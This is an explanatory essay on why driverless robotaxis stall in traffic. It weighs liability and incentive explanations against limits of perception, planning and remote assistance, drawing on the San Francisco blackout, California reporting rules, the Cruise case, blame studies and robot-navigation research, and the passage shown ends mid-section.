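# Why robotaxis stall: liability incentives or limits of perception and planning

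## What counts as a stall, and what the two explanations claim

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that operates in several American cities, makes tens of thousands of paid driverless trips a day in California, according to the figure it gave the state's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026). Now and then one of these cars stalls, which means that it stays stopped fully or partly in a traffic lane when an attentive human driver would have moved.

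Stalled robotaxis hold up traffic, buses and sometimes ambulances, and people disagree about why they stall. The incentive explanation is that developers take more blame for a wrong move than for a needless stop, so they build cars that stop. The technical explanation is that the software cannot make sense of the scene, or that remote help is slow or cannot be reached.

### One car at a dark junction

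On the evening of 20 December 2025, a power cut had darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's cars stood still at the junctions. Fortune (2025) described some that stopped before crossing, with their hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in the middle while drivers swerved round them.

Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that perceive, plan and steer in place of a driver. Waymo designed the system to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, which means halting, giving way in turn and then crossing. Waymo told the regulator that the system sometimes first sends a confirmation request, which asks a person to verify that it should cross. These requests go to remote assistance, staff who answer queries from the cars or suggest a path over a data link but don't normally drive them. The car waits until someone answers. Answers ordinarily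 come promptly, but that evening too many cars sent requests at once, so the answers slowed down and the car stayed where it was.

The car stopped because the dark signal left the system less than certain. A rule in the software then favoured waiting over crossing until someone approved, and the queue of requests delayed recovery. Surer perception would have resolved the uncertainty, a different rule would have let the car cross without approval, and more staff would have shortened the wait. Any one of these changes could have prevented the stall, so it makes little sense to look for a single cause.

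*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons a self-driving car might have to break off its trip. The paper is about privately owned cars, but most of the list also applies to robotaxis. Some reasons are failures in conditions the car ought to handle, such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link or an object on the road. Others arise at the edge of the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. The rest are events that the designers did not consider or thought too unlikely to plan for. A single dark traffic signal lies well inside Waymo's domain, but hundreds of them at once, with every car in the area requesting help, are closer to the third group.

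When a system cannot or should not carry on, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over or braking in its lane, to reach a stopped state called a minimal risk condition. The *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2026, describes this as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". That wording covers both inability and judgement, and the dispute over stalls is largely about which of the two causes them. Kröger and Brettin point out that the condition is only the least risky state available at the time, which does not make it safe, and whether stopping in a live traffic lane can qualify is disputed. The car at the dark junction blocked the road while it waited for an answer in the middle of a trip, but it may never have entered a minimal risk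 condition in the legal sense, since its system had neither failed nor left its domain.

How a stalled car recovers depends on what remote staff can do. California's rules distinguish a remote assistant, who may give the car information, advice or a revised goal, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. If neither can get the car moving, the operator has to send someone to drive it or tow it away, which is called manual retrieval. Recovery can take time even when remote staff respond promptly. In Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*, John Maddox of the robotaxi company Zoox recalled that some of its cars got stuck in an area of Las Vegas blocked by police activity, and that clearing them took about ten minutes even with remote assistants helping. A commentary on the San Francisco blackout from Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School,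 noted that robotaxis also blocked one another, so staff who treat each car as a separate case may struggle to free any of them.

### What California counts

Nobody counts stalls as such, but the nearest official measure in California is the stoppage event, which the California Public Utilities Commission created in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), also known as Decision 24-11-002. A robotaxi has a stoppage event when it has stopped, "cannot proceed without outside assistance", and stays stopped for a set time. That time is 120 seconds for reports on individual incidents and 30 seconds for monthly fleet totals. Outside assistance includes a reply from a remote assistant as well as a person arriving with a tow truck. Waiting at a red light, yielding and picking up passengers do not count as stopping, but if a routine stop turns into a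 stoppage event, the time is measured from when the wheels stopped.

The commissioners settled on this after the parties disagreed over how much companies should report. Commission staff had proposed a report, with a written account, on every minimal risk condition. Waymo, Zoox and Cruise (then also a robotaxi operator) wanted to report only the stops that ended in manual retrieval. San Francisco's transport agencies thought reports of every call for remote assistance could be useful.

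The resulting count misses many stalls. A car that blocks a green light for 25 seconds doesn't appear in it unless someone has to attend in person, and one that blocks the light for 90 seconds appears only as part of a fleet average. A car that sits for three minutes behind a double-parked van and then pulls out unaided isn't a stoppage event, because it needed no help. The count can also include stops that aren't stalls. Waymo told the regulator that unless an expert reviews each stop by hand, it is not always possible to be certain that the remote assistant's help was necessary. The company added that its stoppage events during the blackout may include ordinary traffic, such as a congested merge or a wait behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo has an interest in making the count look inflated, but its point is sound, because a human driver would also have been stuck in some of those places.

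The California Public Utilities Commission's decision sets a minimum list of what operators must record about each event: where the car stood, what it blocked, whether a passenger was on board, how the stop ended and, if staff went out, when they left and arrived. The list has no field for the cause, although the commissioners wrote that they wanted to monitor causes and gave their staff power to add fields. The minimum data therefore describe recovery in some detail but include almost nothing about the trigger or the stopping rule. The earliest figures, for January to March 2025, need separate handling because operators then reported every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help.

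The DMV licenses the vehicles, while the commission licenses the passenger service. The DMV's 2026 rules define a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in an active travel lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. There is no minimum duration, and a stop does not count if the car drives on after a remote assistant confirms that it can go. The new rules do not alter the commission's requirements, as the law blog Inside Global Tech noted, so both definitions apply to operators. The stop at the dark junction would count as a stoppage event after two minutes, but not as an immobilization if the car drove off once it got its answer.

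The California DMV also stopped collecting reports of every "disengagement", meaning each time a company's test car left autonomous mode, and now asks about system failures instead. The department explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it wanted data on real performance problems "rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". That is a sensible aim for a safety regulator, but anyone testing the incentive explanation would want data on those conservative practices.

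### Two claims about what would change

Both explanations become testable once they are put as claims about what would happen if one thing changed and the rest stayed put.

The incentive explanation predicts that stalls would fall if developers were held as fully responsible for the harm of a needless stop as for the harm of wrongful proceeding, which is moving when the car should have stopped or waited. This would happen even if the sensors, the software's ability to interpret the scene, the data link and the staff stayed the same, because developers would have the same cars proceed more often.

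If the technical explanation is right, that reform would achieve little, because stalls will fall only when perception, planning or the support behind the car improves. Much of the engineering literature assumes this view without arguing for it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) sorts publicly reported incidents by whether the weakness lay in perception, planning or control. For example, it attributes robotaxis' repeated unplanned stops in San Francisco's travel lanes to control and planning, and recommends cars that can handle more complex scenes without simply stopping. The survey makes a good case that a stop which lowers the risk of a crash can still obstruct the street. But it can't count as evidence against the incentive explanation, because all its categories are technical. If a car read the scene well enough but stopped because its developer had set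 it to be too cautious, the survey would still class the stop as a planning weakness.

### A rule for sorting stops

A simple piece of arithmetic helps to pull the two apart. It is an aid to thought and does not describe any company's code. Let *p* be the chance, as the system estimates it, that proceeding causes a crash. Let *L* be the cost of that crash and *s* the cost of stopping. Then the car should

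**stop when *p* × *L* exceeds *s*.**

Dividing *s* by *L* gives the stopping threshold, the estimated risk above which the car stops.

The crash risk that justifies a stop depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crash costs $10 million and a stop costs everyone together $200, counting the queue behind the car and a small chance of holding up a fire engine. The operator bears only $20 of that $200, in a refund and staff time. The social threshold is then $200 divided by $10 million, or 2 in 100,000, and the operator's private threshold is $20 divided by $10 million, or 2 in 1,000,000. An operator that counts only its own costs will therefore stop at a tenth of the risk that would justify stopping for the city as a whole.

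| Estimated chance of a crash | Expected crash cost | Operator's choice | Best choice for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | go | go |
| 5 in 1,000,000 | $50 | stop | go |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | stop | stop |

Incentives explain the stop in the middle row and every other stop between the two thresholds. In the bottom row, even an operator who paid the full $200 would stop. If the true risk was tiny and a human driver would have driven on, but the system could not estimate the risk accurately, then uncertainty explains the stall. Stopping was reasonable given the available estimate, even though it turned out to be unnecessary.

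Overstating *L* has the same effect as understating *s*. Suppose the operator pays the whole $200 for a stop but counts a crash as a $100 million loss because it fears losing its permit and its reputation. The threshold is again 2 in 1,000,000. Evening out the blame could therefore mean charging more for stops or reducing the penalty for a crash to match the harm it does.

The remedies also overlap, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. Better perception can prevent stops of either kind. If an upgrade lowers the estimate in the middle row from 5 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, the car goes, even though the incentives haven't changed. Fairer blame prevents only the stops between the thresholds. Both explanations therefore predict a drop in stalls after a software update, and a drop after a change in blame alone would do far more to distinguish them.

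When a car stops to ask for help, the cost of the stop grows with the wait. If a blocked lane costs $20 a minute, a six-second reply costs everyone $2 in total, and asking is worthwhile at any risk above 2 in 10,000,000 (assuming the assistant always gets it right). A ten-minute reply costs $200, so the threshold should be a hundred times higher. A car with a threshold set for six-second replies will keep asking and waiting on an evening when replies take ten minutes, even at risks so low that its own operator would prefer it to go. These stalls happen because the developer used a fixed threshold instead of one that rises with the wait, not because of skewed blame or poor perception.

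Something like this seems to have happened in San Francisco. Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, told a forum of the federal road-safety regulator that the company had learned to identify areas or times in which "that extra level of conservatism is no longer appropriate". In those cases, Axios reported her saying, the car should "trust its opinion and proceed" without a reply. Her account implies that the cars often had a usable estimate and that a separate rule held them back. This is good evidence that the stopping threshold is at least partly a choice, but it does not explain why Waymo had chosen caution.

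### Liability, safety and cost

A developer may be cautious because it doesn't want to hurt anyone, rather than because it fears lawsuits. If it counts a crash at $100 million for that reason, its cars will behave exactly like those of a rival whose lawyers arrived at the same figure. Their behavior would differ only under liability reform, since evening out the blame would move the threshold only for the company that fears lawsuits. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's account of the blackout, gives safety as the motive. In the passage that Stanford CIS quotes, the car may request a confirmation check "to ensure it makes the safest choice". This is weak evidence, since a company worried about liability would give the same reason. Even a sincere concern for safety can be too narrow if it covers the people the car might hit but not the patient in the ambulance behind it.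 Tandon and colleagues cite a report from Austin of a robotaxi that obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a fatal shooting.

Operators also have an incentive to save money on staff, which has little to do with liability. Suppose one more remote assistant costs $50 an hour and prevents one long stop an hour. If preventing that stop saves the operator $20 and the city $200, the operator won't hire the assistant, even though the city would benefit. The shortage of assistants exists because others bear most of the cost of the delay, but to an observer the resulting stall looks like a failure of support and so seems to favor the technical explanation. A charge for each minute of blocked lane could make the hire worthwhile, whereas more lenient treatment of crashes would not.

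## How law, regulation and public blame could reward stopping

Courts, traffic law, licensing authorities and public opinion all affect the consequences a developer faces for a crash or a blocked lane. Most of them penalize a wrongful move far more heavily than a needless stop, as the incentive explanation requires, but the evidence on public opinion is more mixed.

### Lawsuits after a crash

Someone injured by a robotaxi can sue for negligence, arguing that the operator failed to take reasonable care, or for product liability, arguing that the car or its software was defective. Human drivers mostly face negligence claims, but a company that both builds the driving system and runs the taxi service can face both kinds.

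*Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, recounts a Florida case that cost Tesla $243 million. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, went through a stop sign at roughly 60 miles an hour, killing one person and badly injuring another. A jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. A robotaxi has no driver to share the fault, and Waymo accepts liability for its system's driving in advance.

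Judges may also be harder on a self-driving car than on a person. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 967 trial judges a written case in which a taxi hits a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building fools either the human driver or the car's sensors. The case said that the two kinds of taxi have similar accident rates. In the first study, 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi and a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. They assigned 52% on average to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human driver. In the states concerned, a pedestrian who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing. Of the judges who read about the self-driving taxi, 67% gave her a small enough share of the fault to recover something, compared with 51% of those who read about a human driver.

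The other 436 judges set damages for pain and suffering in a case where the taxi company had accepted full liability. They awarded an average of $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human driver, but the median was $100,000 for both. Much of the difference in averages came from the extremes, since fewer judges awarded nothing when the taxi drove itself. The penalty for automation also looks modest compared with an ordinary prejudice. In the first study, judges assigned 47% of the fault to a human driver named Bonnie, which was not reliably different from the share they assigned to the self-driving taxi.

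In both studies the taxi should have stopped and didn't. People stuck behind a stalled robotaxi have much weaker claims. American courts generally don't award negligence damages to strangers who lose only time or money, so the commuter who misses a meeting and the shop that misses a delivery bear their own losses. A patient in a delayed ambulance may have suffered physical harm, but she would have to prove that the delay made her condition worse. Lawsuits would make the operator pay very little of the $200 that a stop cost everyone in the earlier example.

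Large operators can insure against damages, though, so damages alone probably don't explain why some cars are very cautious. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, self-driving safety specialist Phil Koopman argues that insurance is only a weak motive for safety, since a manufacturer may still profit while paying somewhat higher premiums. If he is right, insurance costs also give manufacturers little reason to make cars stop needlessly.

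### Stopping can be an offence

When one vehicle runs into the back of another, courts in many American states presume that the rear driver was at fault, because drivers are supposed to leave themselves room to stop. The rear driver can try to rebut this, for instance by showing that the car in front braked suddenly for no reason. The presumption gives some protection to the operator of a robotaxi that brakes too readily. If the robotaxi stops for a plastic bag and someone hits it from behind, the other driver's insurer will probably pay, whereas the operator will probably have to pay if the robotaxi drives on and hits a person.

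Leaving a robotaxi stopped across a junction is part of how the company drives it. Tort law often distinguishes acts from omissions, and a passer-by usually has no duty to pull a stranger out of a river, but a company that sends a car into traffic is not in that position. Human drivers can commit an offence by stopping. California's Vehicle Code forbids drivers to stop completely on a public road in a way that blocks the normal movement of traffic, unless the stop is necessary for safe operation or to comply with the law. In many states a court can treat a breach of a traffic law as evidence of negligence, so an unlawful stop could also weaken the protection of the rear-end presumption.

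The exception for safe operation is broad, because an operator can argue that each stop was necessary given what the system could tell about the scene. The same stop might be unlawful if courts judged it by what an attentive human driver would have known. The choice between these standards decides whether poor perception counts as an excuse for stalling.

Enforcement of laws against needless stops has also been weak. Until California introduced new penalties in 2026, police who found an empty robotaxi blocking a lane had no driver to ticket, so operators faced little penalty.

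### Permits and the Cruise case

Losing a state permit ends an operator's whole business in that state, which no ordinary damages award would do. Every developer knows Cruise's case.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a minimal risk manoeuvre that a city would usually want because it clears the lane, but here the car would have done far less harm by staying where it was and blocking the street.

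The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by initially failing to show officials the footage of the dragging. Only the finding that the cars were unsafe bears on whether a car should move or stay.

Cruise paid a settlement for the injury, which Changing Lanes puts at between $8 million and $12 million. For its conduct afterwards, the California Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, and federal authorities imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine over incomplete or false crash reports. Changing Lanes regards the settlement and the state fine as trivial and argues that Cruise failed because of its lack of candour with the DMV. Its parent, General Motors, had already lost more than $10 billion on the company by then, roughly a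 thousand times the settlement.

That reading probably goes too far, though it is plausible. The DMV's safety finding was a ground for suspension in its own right, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been honest, though perhaps for a shorter time. Waymo, which Changing Lanes credits with prompt and unredacted reports, kept operating after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. But the two crashes were too different to show how much candour helped.

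Cruise's next step supports the incentive explanation more directly. In November 2023, it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after certain crashes instead of pulling over. Cruise had faced heavy penalties after one of its cars moved when it shouldn't have, and it responded by making its cars stop in the lane more often. The change was also right on safety grounds, because a car that may have someone underneath it should not move. The case is therefore less useful for telling whether Cruise acted out of fear of punishment or concern for the person under the car.

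No operator has had a comparable shock over blocked lanes. On 8 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, wrote to developers about a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) explains that the letter named no company and set no performance standard, although it threatened enforcement against developers that failed to act. A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin then introduced would go further. It would let authorities order cars to avoid an emergency area, give operators two minutes to comply, and back its requirements with civil penalties. For now, an operator has much more reason to fear a suspension over a crash than a penalty for blocking a fire engine.

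### Whether people blame action more

Bad publicity can drive away an operator's passengers, weaken its political support and push regulators to act. It would reward stopping only if people blamed a robotaxi more for harm it does by moving than for harm it does by staying put.

People tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, a well-documented tendency that psychologists call omission bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a 2021 meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples, found a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests pointed to publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, the same 151 people rated both a harmful act and a harmful omission involving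 physical injury. On average, they rated the act 19.96 for wrongness and the omission 11.81, about 40% lower.

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people. In the first, a car could stay in its lane and brake hard, which might hit a pedestrian, or swerve, which might hit a bystander. The researchers varied the chances of each collision and sometimes left them unknown. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, 70% chose staying in the lane, according to Mobility Lab. People treated staying and braking as a reasonable default even where it did not minimise the expected harm. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), a review that covers the same experiment, adds that people consistently answered "never swerve" more often for autonomous cars than for human drivers.

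In the second experiment, people judged the car after learning that it had hit someone. The bad outcome changed their view of staying in its lane and braking less than their view of swerving. This result would matter to a developer's lawyers because jurors know the outcome when they judge a crash. But an emergency stop lasts a few seconds and responds to an immediate danger. People who approve of it may not tolerate a car that sits at a junction for ten minutes.

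Other experiments suggest the opposite for machines, with people blaming them more for doing nothing than for acting. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz asked 633 people about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless it was diverted onto a side track, where it would kill one. Participants marked blame on a slider. Under neutral wording, they blamed a human repairman more for diverting the train (47.9) than for leaving it alone (27.8), but blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving it alone (31.4) than for diverting it (24.0). If people judge robotaxis the same way, they might blame one for sitting still while an ambulance waits behind it.

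The finding is fragile. A second experiment with 941 people failed to reproduce it, and a third, with 423, found a similar pattern for the mechanical-looking robot, but it was not statistically significant. The reversal also depended on appearance, since people judged a humanoid robot, and a stationary system described simply as an AI, much as they judged the human. A robotaxi looks like a machine, but people often talk about it as an AI, so it isn't clear which result would apply. Many participants, about a third in the first experiment, refused to blame a machine at all, and in a real case they would presumably blame the company.

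Studies comparing blame for autonomous cars and human drivers also have mixed results. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* describes six crash scenarios that were identical except for who was driving. People blamed the autonomous car more than the human driver in five and much less in the sixth. The first two studies in *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, with no difference between humans and machines. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, reports that blame also varies with how hard the situation was. People may therefore blame a car more for stalling at an easy junction than at a difficult one.

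None of these experiments tested how people judge a car that blocks a street when it could safely have gone on. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) comes closest. It reports a representative German survey in which people chose manoeuvres in pictures of everyday traffic. Their choices differed significantly from pure collision avoidance, and they would accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. Krügel and Uhl argue that braking doesn't avoid the ethical question, because every manoeuvre shifts risk from some people to others. These findings suggest the public may want less caution than a developer who fears headlines would choose. Stalls also make headlines, as they did during the San Francisco blackout, and a stalled car stays put long enough for people to film it. Publicity therefore gives the incentive explanation less support than permits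 do.

### A planning model built around fault

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a driving model from the self-driving technology company Mobileye that is built around responsibility for crashes. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbour swerves. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and can cope with reasonable mistakes by others. It is a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm someone.

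The model formalises five rules of ordinary good driving. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not simply take right of way, which is for others to give, and it must be careful where it can't see far. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

***d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B***

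Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front. The rear car takes time *ρ* to respond, during which it might still accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at *b* or more. The front car brakes at *B* at most. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

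Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, about 22 miles an hour, with a response time of half a second, acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front one. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from Mobileye. The distance is then 5 + 0.25 + 15.125 − 6.25, or about 14 metres.

How cautiously the car drives depends on the assumptions in the formula. If they allow for the front car stopping dead, *B* becomes infinite, the last term vanishes and the gap grows to about 20 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this extreme case to show that a very safe setting stops traffic from flowing normally. They ask regulators to set reasonable values so that each developer doesn't have to decide alone how much risk to accept.

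They also require the model to be useful, meaning it should produce agile driving. Their example of a useless rule is one that forbids a car to affect anyone else. A car that wanted to change lanes would then have to wait for a gap so large that nobody behind needed to slow down, and it would hold up traffic while it waited. Excessive caution is therefore a design failure in the published model that relies most on blame, which counts against the view that planning around blame must produce stalls.

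But RSS divides responsibility less evenly than its usefulness requirement suggests. Under the following-distance rule, the rear car must be ready for the front car to brake at any rate up to *B*, whatever the reason. If the front car stops for no reason and the rear car hits it, the rear car is responsible. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of duties and permissions, describes avoiding aggressive driving as an obligation but driving assertively as only a permission, so a car that is allowed to go breaks no rule by waiting.

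RSS also forbids a stationary car to start while the gap ahead is below the minimum. With the inputs above, the minimum between two stationary cars is less than half a metre, so the following-distance rule would hardly ever strand a robotaxi. The rules on right of way and poor visibility, which require the car to make assumptions about what other people will do, would be more likely to strand one.

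This shows that a developer can design a planner to account for who would be at fault in a crash, but not that the cars stalling in San Francisco work that way. Mobileye proposed RSS, and its publication is not evidence that Waymo, Zoox or Tesla uses it or has chosen similar settings.

### Crashes that are someone else's fault

Fault also affects how companies report their safety. Some supporters of robotaxis want to count only the crashes that a robotaxi caused. They argue that an operator's reputation shouldn't suffer for other people's mistakes, and that the cars' sensors now record enough to work out who was to blame.

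Koopman objects with a thought experiment. In it, a robotaxi brakes more suddenly than people do, so drivers behind keep hitting it, and it crashes twice as often as a human driver. The other drivers are legally at fault every time, but that doesn't make the robotaxi's passengers any safer. If only at-fault crashes were counted, the robotaxi would have none, and its developer would have little reason to soften the braking. If every crash were counted, the developer would see how many crashes the sudden stops lead to.

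Koopman also doubts that anyone can assign blame reliably. Fault is often shared, states divide it differently, and court cases can take years. Companies hold most of the evidence and have an interest in how others interpret it. He describes a crash that injured one person in each vehicle after a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding car. The operator put most of the fault on the other driver, but that driver's speeding didn't make the turn a good decision.

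Koopman would use total harm per mile as the main measure and count at-fault crashes separately once someone independent can assign the blame. Comparing the two would show whether robotaxis had made the roads safer or only shifted blame to human drivers.

Koopman's argument supports the incentive explanation for abrupt braking, since a developer judged on fault alone has a reason to accept stops that harm other people. It applies less to stalls, because a robotaxi that blocks a street without being hit appears in neither of his figures. An operator could improve on both while its cars delayed more ambulances.

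### The same cars also move when they shouldn't

Robotaxis have driven into flooded roads and work zones, mistakes that should be rare if developers fear blame for moving. According to Changing Lanes, the Austin school district documented at least 25 times in the 2025–26 school year when Waymo's cars passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, but the violations continued into January, and there was another in March.

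These facts fit poorly with the incentive explanation. The law on school buses is clear, the likely victims are children, and a school district was counting the violations. It's hard to think of a mistake that would bring more blame. Waymo had strong reasons to fix the problem and tried to, but did not succeed at first. Since the incentives were already in place, the failure looks like a limit on what the system could do.

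NHTSA's letter supports the same conclusion. According to Fischer, the agency complained about driverless cars that drove straight into active emergency scenes as well as cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some cars failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that isn't good enough for the job even though nothing in it is broken.

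Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards*, based on a video from August 2026, describes a car in Austin that turned right into an area closed off by bollards, stopped briefly and then pushed out between two of them, hitting both. A planner built mainly to avoid blame should have kept the car stalled there rather than hit the bollards.

Tesla may have different incentives. Changing Lanes argues that the company pushes liability onto others wherever it can, while Waymo accepts it. If liability drives caution, Tesla's cars should move when they shouldn't more often than Waymo's, and stall less often. One video can't show whether they do. The companies also use different technology, so even a reliable difference between the fleets could come from liability or technology.

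The best reply to the whole objection is that a planner acts on an estimate of the risk, which can be too high or too low. The car may be too cautious when the system registers uncertainty, and dangerous when the system is wrong with high confidence. Suppose a car uses the operator's threshold from the earlier example, 2 in a million, and stops needlessly at a dark junction because it overestimates the risk. Later it misclassifies a school bus with its stop arm out as an ordinary parked bus. It estimates the risk at 1 in 10 million, although the true figure is 1 in 1,000, and drives past. Fear of blame can explain why the threshold is low, but a low threshold won't make the car stop when the estimate is this far below the true risk.

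This reply explains how both kinds of error can occur together, and it seems right as far as it goes, but it also lends considerable support to the technical explanation. In the example, if the developer cut the threshold to a tenth, the car would still pass the bus but would stop at more junctions. (In one of the real school-bus cases, a remote assistant's answer also played a part, so the car's own estimate was not the only possible source of failure.) Harsher penalties for wrongful movement could therefore add stalls without preventing the mistakes that prompted the penalties, unless they also led the developer to improve the car's estimates.

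## How uncertainty in perception and planning ends in a stop

A robotaxi estimates risk and compares the estimate with a limit its developer sets. Wherever that limit is set, each step in making the estimate adds uncertainty. In an unusual scene, the uncertainty can grow until waiting is the only option within the limit, even though a person could drive through.

### From a doubtful detection to a stop

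Tandon and colleagues describe the usual software as a chain of steps. Perception finds and classifies objects using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Prediction estimates where each object will go, planning picks a path that avoids them all, and control steers and brakes. Some newer systems merge these steps into one neural network, which makes uncertainty harder to trace but doesn't remove it.

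Suppose a robotaxi is about to turn right, and a person in a high-visibility jacket is standing at the kerb. (All the figures here are invented.) Perception gives a 90% chance that this is a road worker and a 10% chance that it is a pedestrian waiting to cross. Prediction has to account for both possibilities. A worker steps into the car's path in 1 such turn in 1,000, and a waiting pedestrian in 1 in 10, so the combined chance is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.1 in 100. If the car would fail to brake in time in 1 of every 1,000 of those cases, the crash risk of the turn is about 11 in a million. If the system were certain that the person was a worker, the risk would be 1 in a million, so a 10% doubt about who the person is makes the turn look about eleven times as dangerous.

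Two more people in the same kind of jacket bring the risk to about 33 in a million. The planner then scores the other paths. Steering wide of the three people halves the risk to them but adds 10 in a million from traffic in the next lane. Passing them at walking pace makes the car a tenth as likely to brake too late.

| Path | Estimated chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Turn at normal speed | 33 in a million |
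| Swing wide | 26 in a million |
| Creep round | 3.3 in a million |
| Wait | close to zero |

If the limit is 2 in a million, no moving path passes and the car waits.

The planner repeats this calculation as new observations arrive, so most hesitations end quickly, for example when someone walks off or the cameras get a better view. The car stalls when waiting brings no new information. Three workers who will be at that kerb all afternoon look much the same after a minute as they did at first, so the planner reaches the same answer. A human driver would probably creep forward and watch how they react.

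### The freezing robot problem

In 2010, well before robotaxis were common, the roboticists Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this kind of stop, which they called the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complicated enough, a robot's planner rejects every way forward, and the robot halts or makes needless evasive moves, although a way through usually exists. *Frozone* (2020), which presents a method for steering robots through crowds, defines freezing more narrowly, as a situation in which every velocity available to the robot might lead to a collision.

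Growing uncertainty about where people will move is probably one reason robotaxis stall. Suppose a person is walking towards a car along a closed street 6 metres wide, and the software knows her sideways speed only to within half a metre per second (one standard deviation). A simple forecast multiplies that error by time, so her position is uncertain by half a metre after one second and by 2 metres after four. By then, a band wide enough to contain her 95% of the time extends about 4 metres to either side. That is wider than the street, so the forecast treats the whole street as blocked by one walker. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies this "uncertainty explosion" as one cause of freezing. It also describes a second problem, in which crowds hide the landmarks a robot uses to work out where it is.

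Many researchers therefore tried to predict each person's movements more precisely, or capped the forecast's uncertainty, reasoning that the robot would soon replan anyway. Both approaches help in sparse crowds. But in his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argued that even perfect prediction would leave the robot frozen in a dense crowd.

If two people are side by side in the same street, 2 metres and 4 metres from the left kerb, they leave three gaps, each 2 metres wide. The car needs a gap of 3 metres, including clearance, so even an exact prediction of where they will walk would only confirm that it can't get through.

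The thesis makes the point with the expected cost of a path. In simplified form,

***J*(*r*) = the sum over every *h* of *P*(*h*) × *c*(*r*, *h*)**

where *r* is a path for the robot, *h* is one combination of paths for everyone else, *P*(*h*) is the chance of that combination, and *c* is the cost of the robot's path, made up of its length and a penalty for collisions. Perfect prediction leaves a single *h* with a probability of 1. Each person added to a fixed area still takes up some of the free space, so the cost of even the cheapest path goes up. Adding uncertainty spreads people over more of the area and makes matters worse, but the robot would have frozen without it.

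The error is in *P*(*h*), the planner's prediction of how people will move, which stays the same whatever the robot does. The planner therefore assumes that the two walkers would stay shoulder to shoulder and walk straight into the car. But people make room for each other. In pedestrian footage that Trautman examined, a group walking abreast changed course once they saw someone coming the other way, and a gap opened.

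### How mutual adjustment reopens a path

Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. The planner still starts from a separate forecast for each, but multiplies them by a factor that is small whenever a pair comes too close:

**1 − *α* × exp(−*d*² ÷ 2*k*²)**

Here *d* is the distance between the pair, *k* sets the safety margin and *α* sets how strongly the model rules out close approaches.

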